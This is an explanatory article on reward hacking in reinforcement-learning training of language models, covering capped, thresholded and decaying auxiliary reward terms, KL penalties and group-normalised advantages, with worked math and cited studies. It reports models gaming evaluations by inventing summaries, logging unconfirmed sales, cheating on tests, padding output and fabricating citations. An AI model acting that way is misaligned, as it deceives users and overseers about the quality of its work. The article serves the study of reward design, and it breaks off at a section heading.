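# Bounded reward terms and the plateau they produce in reward hacking

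## Auxiliary reward terms and how training exploits them

An auxiliary reward term is a reward or penalty that designers add to the main reward when they train a model by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a language model that answers questions, the main reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An auxiliary term might add a little for using a search tool, or subtract a little for running too long. Models often exploit these terms in ways nobody intended, for instance by searching when there is nothing to look up. Designers commonly respond by capping the term, so that beyond some point more of the behaviour adds no further reward. The behaviour may then level off, but how the designer sets the cap determines where this happens and whether the answers are any good by then.

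### How a reward changes a language model

In each round of training, the current model, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes one or more responses. A program or a second model scores them. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage, or how much better it scored than expected, and changes the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Larger advantages produce larger changes. The next round uses the updated model.

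*ATTRICITE* (2026), for example, is a 4-billion-parameter model trained to find the paper that belongs at a given citation in a scientific text. For each training passage, its developers sampled eight attempts and gave each a binary reward for whether the model picked the paper that the original author cited. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25.

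GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used in *ATTRICITE*, is distinguished by its use of the group's average score as the expected score. The older PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score, and measures each response against that prediction. GRPO needs no critic, which makes it considerably simpler. In its usual form, it also divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. The two algorithms are otherwise similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that both clip the update to limit how far one step can move a response's probability.

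Many set-ups also charge the model for drifting. The reference policy is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty is a charge for the distance between the two models' output distributions:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL divergence, the measure of distance here, is zero when the distributions match and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β scales the penalty on this distance. When β is high, the penalty for the drift needed to earn a small bonus may outweigh the bonus.

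### Proxy reward and true reward

Training maximises a proxy reward, which is rarely identical to the true reward, meaning what the designer wants. In practice, the true reward is a held-out measure not used in training, such as a human check that answers are correct and honestly sourced. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the true reward, or that reduce it.

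Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π collects. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no switch between the robot's fixed cleaning plans raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

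Skalse and colleagues prove a much more restrictive result for policies that can act at random, as language models do. Over the set of all such policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless one of them is constant or the two rank all policies identically. A capped bonus is not exempt, because it still varies below the cap. But the definition covers only whether some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A designer mostly needs to know whether training will reach such a change and how much the proxy gains on the way. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave the case of limited optimisation open.

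### How often current models do it

Researchers also use a broader term, specification gaming, for meeting a stated objective literally while violating its intent. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user clearly would not want. In one, the model must summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model can leave that summary blank or invent one that passes the format check. In another, a sales agent short of its quota can log a sale that the customer has not confirmed. Every frontier model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time.

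Their comparison of four pairs of open-weight models is more useful for designing rewards. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in one case with preference training added. The second model always gamed more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which may be because so much of this training uses code. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models that share a base. V3, which learned mainly from example answers, gamed 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, gamed 13.9%. The two models differ in their whole post-training, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

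Most of those models date from 2025. Newer ones range from almost never cheating to cheating in most runs. In early December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported that the agent cheated in 0.8% of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's news report on the same test, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

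A low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's scenarios, but a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reported about 10% and 30% on a different benchmark. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. None of these tests isolates an auxiliary term, but a designer who adds one should probably assume that the model will find whatever the term unintentionally rewards.

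### Why designers add terms anyway

Designers usually add auxiliary reward terms because the main reward gives too little to learn from. If the model samples eight responses to a hard question, all eight may be wrong. Every score then equals the average, 0, so the algorithm has no signal to learn from. A right-or-wrong reward also leaves out a lot that designers care about. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it can be insensitive to length and to whether the reasoning had already reached the answer.

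A grading program cannot score a final answer it cannot find, so the original recipe for DeepSeek's R1 added a format reward with a weight of 0.1 to the accuracy reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes that weight as small enough not to dominate and large enough to keep the format from collapsing.

Newer recipes use more reward terms. *ToolSciVer* (2026), a system that checks scientific claims with visual tools, combines rewards for the answer and its format with a penalty for overlong responses, a coefficient that favours correct answers reached with few tool calls, and a penalty for malformed tool calls. That last penalty has a floor of −1.5, so bounded terms are already part of ordinary practice.

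Each added reward term gives the model one more thing to exploit, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, researchers rewarded a model for naming the better of two research ideas and for putting its answer in the right format. Late in training, the responses grew much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens (a token is a word or part of one), just enough to earn both rewards, and the reward recovered. The model had stopped reasoning, which was a loss here because the researchers wanted the reasoning.

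Rewards that count things encourage models to pad their output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques with a reward for recall, roughly the share of the human critics' points that it covered. The model produced far too many critiques, and its benchmark results fell as its training reward rose. The researchers switched to a measure that also accounted for surplus points, but in longer runs the model began repeating identical critiques. Padding also appeared in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where a model names the emotions in a video. A longer list of emotion words was more likely to include a match, and the main reward did not penalize synonyms, so the lists grew until the researchers added a length penalty as an auxiliary term.

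### A bonus for citations

A bonus for citations makes the mechanism easy to follow. Let a model earn 1 for a correct answer plus 0.05 for each citation:

R = c + b·n

where c is 1 or 0, n is the number of citations and b is 0.05. The designer hopes for well-sourced answers. But twenty extra citations now pay as much as being right, and a wrong answer with 25 citations (1.25) beats a correct one with three (1.15).

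Training can increase citations without sampling such an extreme response. Suppose all eight responses to a hard question are wrong and they carry between two and six citations, four on average. The response with six has an advantage of +0.10 and the response with two has −0.10. Because the rewards differ only through citations, the whole update favours citing more. The same happens on easy questions where all eight responses are right. The number of citations is the gamed quantity, the measurable behaviour that the auxiliary term rewards, and it gradually rises whether or not the sources are useful. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, a policy that is right 80% of the time with three citations scores 0.95 on the proxy, while one that is right 60% of the time with twelve scores 1.20.

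There is some evidence that a crude evaluator would behave like this bonus. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) trained a preference model, which predicts which of two answers a judge would favour, only on the surface features of citations. It preferred the output of post-trained models to that of base models 86% of the time, and holding the citation count fixed showed that it was rewarding quantity. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause, since instruction-following alone could produce the same pattern and the study did not change any reward during training.

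A designer can reward quality rather than quantity. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, rewards the fraction of citations that point to a source the system holds, along with a judge model's rating of whether those sources support the claims. A fraction cannot exceed 1, so this format reward is bounded, and padding a report with invented references lowers it. However, the design requires a judge model, whose ratings are themselves a proxy.

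### Caps, thresholds and decay

Suppose the designer keeps the simple count and limits what it can pay. Write B(n) for the bonus on a response with n citations.

A **cap** N is the value of n above which the bonus B(n) = b·min(n, N) stops increasing. With b = 0.05 and N = 10, the maximum bonus is 0.50.

**Saturation** is the state in which further citations add little or no reward. A hard cap produces it abruptly. A smooth curve such as B(n) = C·(1 − exp(−n/s)) approaches its ceiling C gradually, at a rate set by s, so each citation adds less reward than the one before but always adds some.

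A **threshold** is a level of the gamed quantity at which the term starts, stops or changes the reward it gives, for example B(n) = C if n ≥ T and 0 otherwise. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes LASER, a method that gives a fixed bonus when a response stays within a target length, but only if the answer is correct. A condition like this correctness requirement is a **gate**.

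**Shape decay** lowers the reward exponentially once the gamed quantity n passes a threshold T: B(n) = C·exp(−(n − T)/s) for n above T. If the threshold is ten citations, adding an eleventh reduces the reward. S-GRPO applies exponential decay to reasoning, giving a correct answer less reward the later the model stops to give it.

With b = 0.05, C = 0.50, and N, T and s all equal to 10, the bonuses come out as follows.

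| Rule | 5 citations | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Cap | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smooth saturation | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Threshold bonus | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cap, then shape decay | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

**Scheduled decay** lowers the term's weight as training proceeds, regardless of the response: b(t) = b₀·2^(−t/h), where t is the training step and h is the number of steps in which the weight halves. With b₀ = 0.05 and h = 1,000, a citation adds 0.05 to the reward at the start and about 0.006 after 3,000 steps. At any step, more citations still earn more reward, but the gain shrinks over training relative to the reward for a correct answer. No published study seems to vary cap, threshold and decay together, so their joint effect is known only from arithmetic and from experiments that vary one setting at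 a time.

### Three curves that can go flat

A plateau is a flat stretch of a training curve. With a bounded term, the proxy reward, the gamed quantity and the true reward do not necessarily plateau together. If a citation bonus is capped at ten citations, it stops growing once nearly every answer has ten, but the proxy reward flattens only if accuracy has also stopped improving. The citation count may settle near ten, but the cap does not discourage higher counts, since fifteen citations get the same bonus as ten. Meanwhile, the true reward can keep falling if the model reaches ten by citing papers that do not exist.

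Without a ceiling, the true and proxy rewards rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing, a pattern Skalse and colleagues draw from earlier experiments. The nine-token forecaster, by contrast, had a flat output length and a reward that had returned to roughly its old level. Someone looking only at the reward curve would have seen a drop followed by a recovery.

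## Working out whether a term will keep growing or settle

A designer can often predict before training whether a gamed quantity will settle and roughly where. The prediction depends on the shape of the reward term and whatever counteracts it, usually a penalty that rises with the behaviour or a KL penalty. It also depends on a few assumptions that may not hold in real training runs.

### Following the slope

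In the simplest case, nothing opposes the term. We treat the gamed quantity x as a continuous number that starts at 0, and measure time t in arbitrary units. We assume that training changes x at a speed equal to the slope of the reward, which is the rate at which reward increases with x.

A linear term, r = x, has a slope of 1 everywhere, so x = t and growth never slows. A hard cap at N has the same slope up to N and no slope after it, so x rises to N and stops. The sigmoid r = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that designers also use to bound the scores of learned reward models, has a slope that shrinks but never reaches zero:

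dx/dt = 1/(2 + e^x + e^(−x))

Integrating from x = 0 gives

2x + e^x − e^(−x) = t

For large x the term e^x dominates, so x is close to ln t. The worked example below gives the value of x under each rule.

| Time | Linear | Hard cap at 5 | Sigmoid | Reward under the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.865 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

With a sigmoid, x keeps growing, but only logarithmically. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to x, which passes 5 at about t = 158 and 10 at about t = 22,000. The difference from a hard cap may not matter in a short run, but it does in a long one.

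Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general version of this for linear classifiers. If the data can be separated perfectly and the loss approaches its lower limit exponentially, the gradient is never zero at any finite setting of the weights. The weights keep growing like log t while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Similarly, in the table, the reward rises by 0.01 between t = 100 and t = 1,000, which would look flat on most plots, while x rises by half. The slowing also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, which is used to train most language models, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so it can undo part of the slowing.

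A ceiling on a reward limits how far the reward can grow, but not necessarily the behaviour that earns it. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), which discusses coding agents that revise their own work, argues that if every round raises a score with a fixed ceiling, the gains add up to at most the room left, so they must shrink towards zero. Because a training reward close to its plateau proves little by itself, *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which fits curves to training runs, diagnoses hacking by comparing the training reward with a held-out one.

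A hard cap ends the incentive for any response that reaches it, because all amounts at or above the cap earn the same reward. But a language model's responses vary, and those below the cap still earn more by moving up. If training shifts all the responses together, the slope of the average reward equals the share of responses still below the cap. Suppose the cap is ten citations and the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The average count then rises at half speed when it reaches 10, at 16% of full speed at 12 and at 2% at 14. So the average drifts somewhat past the cap and stops, in practice, when hardly any sampled response falls below it. The drift is smaller if the responses become more alike during training.

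### Adding a cost

Most gamed behaviours carry some penalty. The designer may subtract reward for each tool call or token, or extra material may crowd out correct answers and lower the main reward. Let k be the penalty per unit of x.

With a linear bonus of b per unit and a linear cost of k per unit, the net reward is (b − k)x. If b is above k, x rises to whatever limit exists, such as the maximum response length, and if b is below k, x falls to zero. Tuning b against k therefore can't make x settle at a value in between, and a small change in either number can flip the result.

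With a hard cap, the net reward is b·min(x, N) − kx. If b exceeds k, this rises until x reaches N and then falls, so x settles at exactly N. Without the kx term, every x at or above N would earn the same reward. Any b greater than k produces the same plateau.

A smooth ceiling gives a resting point that depends on everything. For the smooth bonus defined earlier, C·(1 − e^(−x/s)), the slope is (C/s)·e^(−x/s). Setting the slope equal to k and solving for x gives

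x = s·ln(C/(s·k))

provided the starting slope C/s is greater than k; otherwise x stays at zero. As a worked example, take C = 1, s = 5 and k = 0.02. The resting point is 5·ln(10), or 11.5. Doubling the ceiling to 2 moves it only to 15.0, an increase of 3.5. Doubling the cost moves it down by the same amount, to 8.0. Because both enter through a logarithm, a designer can misjudge them by a factor of two without much changing. That is a real advantage over the linear bonus.

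The resting point is more sensitive to the scale s. Doubling s to 10 raises the resting point to 16.1, but increasing s beyond about 18 lowers it. At s = 50, the bonus rises so slowly at first that it no longer offsets the cost, and x falls to zero.

With any positive penalty, the smooth bonus has a finite optimum that more training does not move. Reducing the penalty tenfold, to 0.002, moves the optimum out to 23.0. With no penalty, there is no optimum, and the bonus keeps growing logarithmically, which is slow but unbounded.

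### Adding a KL penalty

The KL penalty charges for changing the model rather than for the behaviour. Its effect has an exact formula. Write r(y) for the total reward of a response y and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference policy. The policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence is

p(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training to the optimum thus takes the reference policy and multiplies the weight of each response by e^(r/β).

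Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy q, putting the definition of p into the objective and rearranging yields

average reward of q − β·KL(q, π_ref) = β·ln Z − β·KL(q, p)

β·ln Z does not depend on q, and KL(q, p) reaches its minimum of zero only at q = p, so p is the only optimum. The optimum always exists if the reward has an upper limit. Without one, it exists only if the reference policy makes high-reward responses rare enough.

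A bounded reward also limits how far the optimum can move from the reference policy. If r lies between 0 and C, then e^(r/β) lies between 1 and e^(C/β), and so does Z, the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy. Therefore, no response can become more than e^(C/β) times as likely as it was under that policy.

That sounds reassuring until one puts numbers in. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's responses show some behaviour, that these earn the full bonus C, and that all other responses earn nothing. The formula then gives the behaviour's share at the optimum:

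| C/β | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.73% |
| 5 | 12.9% |
| 10 | 95.7% |

The earlier citation bonus, capped at ten, has C = 0.50, so β = 0.05 puts it in the last row. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 0.001 as its example of low regularisation. That makes the ratio 500, and a factor of e^500 is too large to restrain anything. Some recent recipes drop the KL penalty entirely. A ceiling on the bonus therefore means little until it is compared with β. The formula can also be used to set the bonus. To keep a behaviour that starts at 0.1% from exceeding 1%, the bonus for it must be at most 2.3β.

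The ceiling also has to apply to the total reward for a response. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) describes a minimal case in which it does not. For a random number of steps, a policy chooses between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0. The reference policy picks each half the time. With β = 1, the optimal policy picks the rewarded action 73% of the time. A run of ten rewarded actions becomes about 45 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a run of twenty about 2,000 times as likely. This ratio grows without limit as runs get longer. An agent that earns a small, fixed bonus for each search, with no limit on the number of searches, is a similar case.

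Some training set-ups loosen the bound further by periodically resetting the reference policy to the current model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the optimum after i rounds is the same as for a penalty of β/i against the original reference. At C/β = 5, the rare behaviour therefore reaches 95.7% after two rounds, compared with 12.9% after one. In the paper's experiments, however, lowering β alone did not reproduce the effects of the resets, which also changed how training unfolded.

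The β in a configuration file may not be the β in the formula either. Programs cannot compute the exact KL divergence over all possible responses, so they estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. Only one of the four combinations, the plain log-ratio estimator in the reward, gave unbiased gradients. The version that GRPO made popular does not optimise the intended objective, although it trained stably in the paper's runs. Putting the log-ratio in the loss is worse because its gradient is zero on average, so it should behave like no penalty, whatever β is. A designer should check which version the training library uses before relying on e^(C/β).

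Raising β, the obvious remedy, can lower accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training on automatically checked answers, reports that raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 in one setting. The penalty pulled the model back to the base model's mix of accepted answers, which includes both genuine solutions and hacks that pass the check. Training with a weaker penalty had produced a better mix.

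### The most reward that a given drift can buy

The same formula tells a designer how much reward is there to be gained. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·ln(p(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Average both sides under p, then under π_ref, and subtract:

reward gain = β·[KL(p, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, p)]

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* and call it the limit of alignment, because no algorithm can gain more reward for the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Earlier work described the gain as growing with the square root of the KL divergence. That is an upper bound, which is exact when rewards follow a bell curve, but rewards from a capped bonus do not follow one.

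For the behaviour that starts at 0.1%, with C = 0.50 and β = 0.05, the two divergences are 6.43 and 3.13, and β times their sum is 0.478. This matches the direct calculation, in which the share rises by 95.6 percentage points and each point is worth 0.005.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive a second form of the result, which is more useful because it needs only the reference policy. A designer can sample responses from the untrained model, score them with the proposed reward and weight each by e^(r/β). The weighted averages predict the reward at the optimum, along with citation count, length or any other measurable property of the responses. In their tests, the reward estimates usually converged with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt. Convergence is slower when β is small, because a few high-reward samples then carry most of the weight. Sampling can also miss rare behaviours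 that a generous bonus can make dominant. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of responses, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

The paper also shows that when a proxy reward differs from the true one, the damage depends on e raised to the difference divided by β, so it can grow very quickly as the penalty weakens. If the difference is a bonus that the designer does not value for its own sake, capping the bonus caps that exponential too. But the paper's worst-case guarantee for bounded rewards contains the constant e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest reward. With M = 1.5 (a correct answer plus a full citation bonus) and β = 0.05, the constant is about 10^27. A true reward between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 1, so the guarantee is uninformative at ordinary settings. It might be useful with a much larger β.

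### A capped citation bonus in numbers

The tilt formula can be used to calculate where the citation bonus settles. Suppose the number of citations in the reference policy's answers follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 2. About 5% of answers then have five or more citations. Suppose also that each citation earns a reward of b, with or without a cap, and ignore correctness for now. The result depends on b and β only through their ratio, b/β.

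Without a cap, the optimal distribution is still Poisson, with its mean multiplied by e^(b/β). With a cap at N, answers with n citations get the weight e^(b·min(n, N)/β), and we calculate the mean by summing over n.

| b/β | Mean, no cap | Mean, cap at 5 | Answers with 5 or more, cap at 5 | Mean, cap at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 41% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 5.0 | 76% | 9.0 |
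| 3 | 40.2 | 5.3 | 91% | 9.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.43 | 100% | 10.21 |

The cap has a large effect when the bonus is strong relative to β, and very little when it is weak. At b/β = 1, a cap at ten lowers the mean only from 5.4 to 5.3, because the KL penalty stops the growth before most answers reach ten. A designer who sees the count level off in such a run could easily conclude that the cap caused the plateau, when it was actually caused by the KL penalty.

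With a strong bonus, the model settles slightly above the cap. An answer with six citations gets the same reward as one with five, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays the same as in the reference policy. Among the reference policy's answers with at least five citations, 69% have exactly five, 23% have six and a few have more, for an average of 5.43. GX-Chen and colleagues state the general rule: when two responses have equal rewards, their relative probabilities do not change, however small β is.

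How far above the cap the model settles depends on how often the reference policy already exceeds it. Suppose the mean is still 2, but each extra citation is two-thirds as likely as the one before. Long lists are then more common than in the Poisson case, and with a cap at five, the mean tends to 7 instead of 5.43. Without a cap, once b/β exceeds 0.41, the bonus for each extra citation more than makes up for its rarity, so no optimum exists and the count grows until the response reaches its maximum length. It is therefore worth measuring the reference policy's actual counts before choosing a cap.

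Without a KL penalty, the reward does not favour five citations over fifty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the same problem for right-or-wrong rewards, where infinitely many policies achieve the maximum. A very small KL penalty selects one of them, the reference policy restricted to responses that earn the maximum, and the 5.43 comes from that policy. But if the network cannot represent that policy, which Dymetman takes to be the normal case, lowering β tends to push training towards a few high-scoring outputs. A real model might then put exactly five citations in every answer, or seven, depending on what it sampled early in training.

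A cap also acts as a target. Each citation up to the cap earns as much as it would without one, so the pressure to add citations stays the same until the answer reaches five. In the reference policy, 95% of answers have fewer than five citations, compared with 9% at b/β = 3. Raising the cap from five to ten raises the mean from 5.3 to 9.9. Even if the designer chose ten as a level that no sensible answer would exceed, the trained model's typical answer will have about ten citations. The designer should therefore set the cap at a number they would be happy to see in nearly every answer.

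### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations treat one gamed quantity at a time and assume that it is unrelated to the quality of the answer and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs can violate all three conditions, and the consequences differ for each.

Several bounded terms can add up to a weakly bounded total. If one behaviour earns five bonuses, each with C/β = 2, the factors of e² multiply to e¹⁰, so the combined ratio is 10. One bonus alone would raise the behaviour's frequency from 0.1% to 0.73%, while all five would raise it to 95.7%. A long, heavily cited answer with many tool calls might well earn several bonuses, so the number to compare with β is the largest total that one response can earn.

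The model may have to give up accuracy to earn the bonus, and capping the bonus limits how much it gives up. Suppose training maximises accuracy plus a bonus between 0 and C. The resulting accuracy can be at most C below the best attainable, because otherwise switching to the most accurate policy would raise the total. With C = 0.50, the model could still lose up to 50 percentage points of accuracy, but an uncapped bonus provides no such limit.

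The argument covers only what the main reward measures. Suppose that 10% of all the reference policy's answers contain an invented source, but 40% of those with five or more citations do. If the bonus is capped at five citations and counts real and invented sources alike, making it strong moves the share of answers with invented sources towards 40%. Theorems that offer reassurance tend to assume that this problem doesn't arise. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that training under a KL penalty can still raise true quality without limit if the errors in the reward are independent of quality and extreme errors are rare enough. A bounded reward rules out extreme errors, but they concede that independence seems to fail in practice.

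The assumption that training reaches the optimum is the hardest to check in advance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter summariser and a seven-billion-parameter chat model. At every level of drift, PPO and GRPO gained substantially less reward than the theoretical limit, while generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one came very close to it. With the usual algorithms, the predicted reward is therefore better read as a maximum than as a forecast.

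Training can also produce behaviour that earns no more reward than the alternatives. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this with a capped bonus. In a small grid world, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It also has three simulated needs, and the bonus at each step is the fall in the sum of their squares. Over an episode, these bonuses add up to the starting sum minus the final sum, so no policy can collect more than 0.75. Metoyer then gave the agent a free action that resets all the needs to zero.

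Ignoring the task is never optimal in this set-up. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting the needs once or twice and still reaching the goal. With the reset action available, PPO agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. These agents collected 93 to 96% of the capped bonus and almost nothing else. Their choices stayed close to random, so Metoyer describes the result as a failure to learn the task rather than a learned habit of pressing reset. Once they had the easy reward, the agents apparently had too little incentive to find the rest.

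The cap did not protect the task from the exploit, but it did limit how much reward the exploit could produce. In a separate test, an uncapped bonus led agents to pick up the key about 297 times per episode in all 20 runs.

Penalizing each press of the reset worked, but only when the penalty was well above the level that theory suggests. In a simplified version of the grid, the optimal policy reaches the goal whatever the penalty, and it stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds about 0.011 per press. PPO solved the task in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer did not test values between 0.01 and 0.1. The agents were small networks learning from scratch, whereas a language model usually starts with some ability at its task, so it is probably less prone to this kind of trap. Still, the experiment shows that a bonus is not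 necessarily safe just because its maximum is smaller than the reward for completing the task.

Another of Metoyer's results concerns the first assumption, that smaller reward differences produce smaller updates. Without the reset action, but with needs that grew back quickly, some agents repeatedly dropped and re-grabbed the key even though this lowered their total reward. This happened in 27 of 60 runs when the algorithm rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard size, and in none of 60 when it did not.

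## How group-normalised training changes the effect of a cap

GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of scores in its group, so a small difference in score between responses can change the model as much as a large one. A cap therefore limits how much reward a bonus can add, but not necessarily how much the bonus changes the model.

### Why a smaller bonus can push just as hard

In a group of responses to one prompt, a response with score R_i has the advantage

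A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group and ε is a tiny constant, such as 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a search agent earns 0.9 for a correct answer plus a small bonus for tool calls that stops growing at 30 calls, as in *LexiHorizon* (2026). Four sampled answers are all correct, with bonuses of 0.045, 0.045, 0.09 and 0.09. All four earn the same 0.9, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The average bonus is 0.0675 and each bonus differs from it by 0.0225, so the standard deviation is also 0.0225. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. If the designer divides every bonus by ten, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, and the advantages change by less than 0.05%, only because of ε.

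Now add a fifth answer that is wrong and earns nothing. The main reward varies within the group, and it takes over.

| Answer | Advantage | Advantage with bonuses divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, smaller bonus | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Correct, larger bonus | +0.56 | +0.51 |
| Wrong | −2.00 | −2.00 |

All four correct answers now have positive advantages. The gap in advantage between answers with the larger and smaller bonus has fallen from 2 to 0.12, and dividing the bonuses by ten cuts it to about 0.01. So the size of the cap matters in mixed groups but hardly matters when every answer in the group gets the same main reward.

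Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general rule. If the bonus is λ·b_i and the main reward is the same throughout the group, then

A_i = (b_i − mean(b)) / (std(b) + ε/λ)

When every response in a group has the same main reward, normalisation cancels the bonus weight λ except for its size relative to ε, the small constant in the denominator. In their experiments, the bonus could add or subtract at most 0.05, while the main reward was +1 or −1. The bonus could therefore never rank a response with the lower main reward above one with the higher, but it could still produce full-sized advantages. They note that the update also depends on clipping, the KL penalty and the gradients.

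This amplification can be useful. Gwak and Ritter rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with its own most common answer and added a bonus based on patterns in its confidence. The two bonuses they tried raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 2 percentage points over training without them. A bonus that tracks something worthwhile can let the model learn from groups that would otherwise provide no training signal, but normalisation equally amplifies a bonus for a count that the model can pad.

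The effect can also destabilise training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies models that recommend lists of items, where each item's reward is based on the share of people who named it. If one list in a group contains an item that one person in 40 named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as it would if all 40 had named the item. In one run, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers added a length control. They describe the amplification as a worst case.

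### How often the bonus acts alone

If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, all G responses in a group get the same main reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) uses this formula to choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. For groups of eight, the probability is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. A bonus therefore gains influence as the model masters its training questions. A gated bonus can be the sole source of reward differences within a group only when every answer is correct, while an ungated one, like the simple citation bonus, can also be the sole source when every answer is wrong.

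Normalisation also lets a count rise further past its cap. In the earlier example of a cap at ten citations, the average count was rising at only 2% of full speed when it reached 14. With normalisation, in groups of eight correct answers, it still rises at about 15% of full speed at that point. Only one group in six then contains an answer below the cap, but that answer typically gets an advantage of about −2.6, whether it is one citation short or five.

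### Normalising each reward separately

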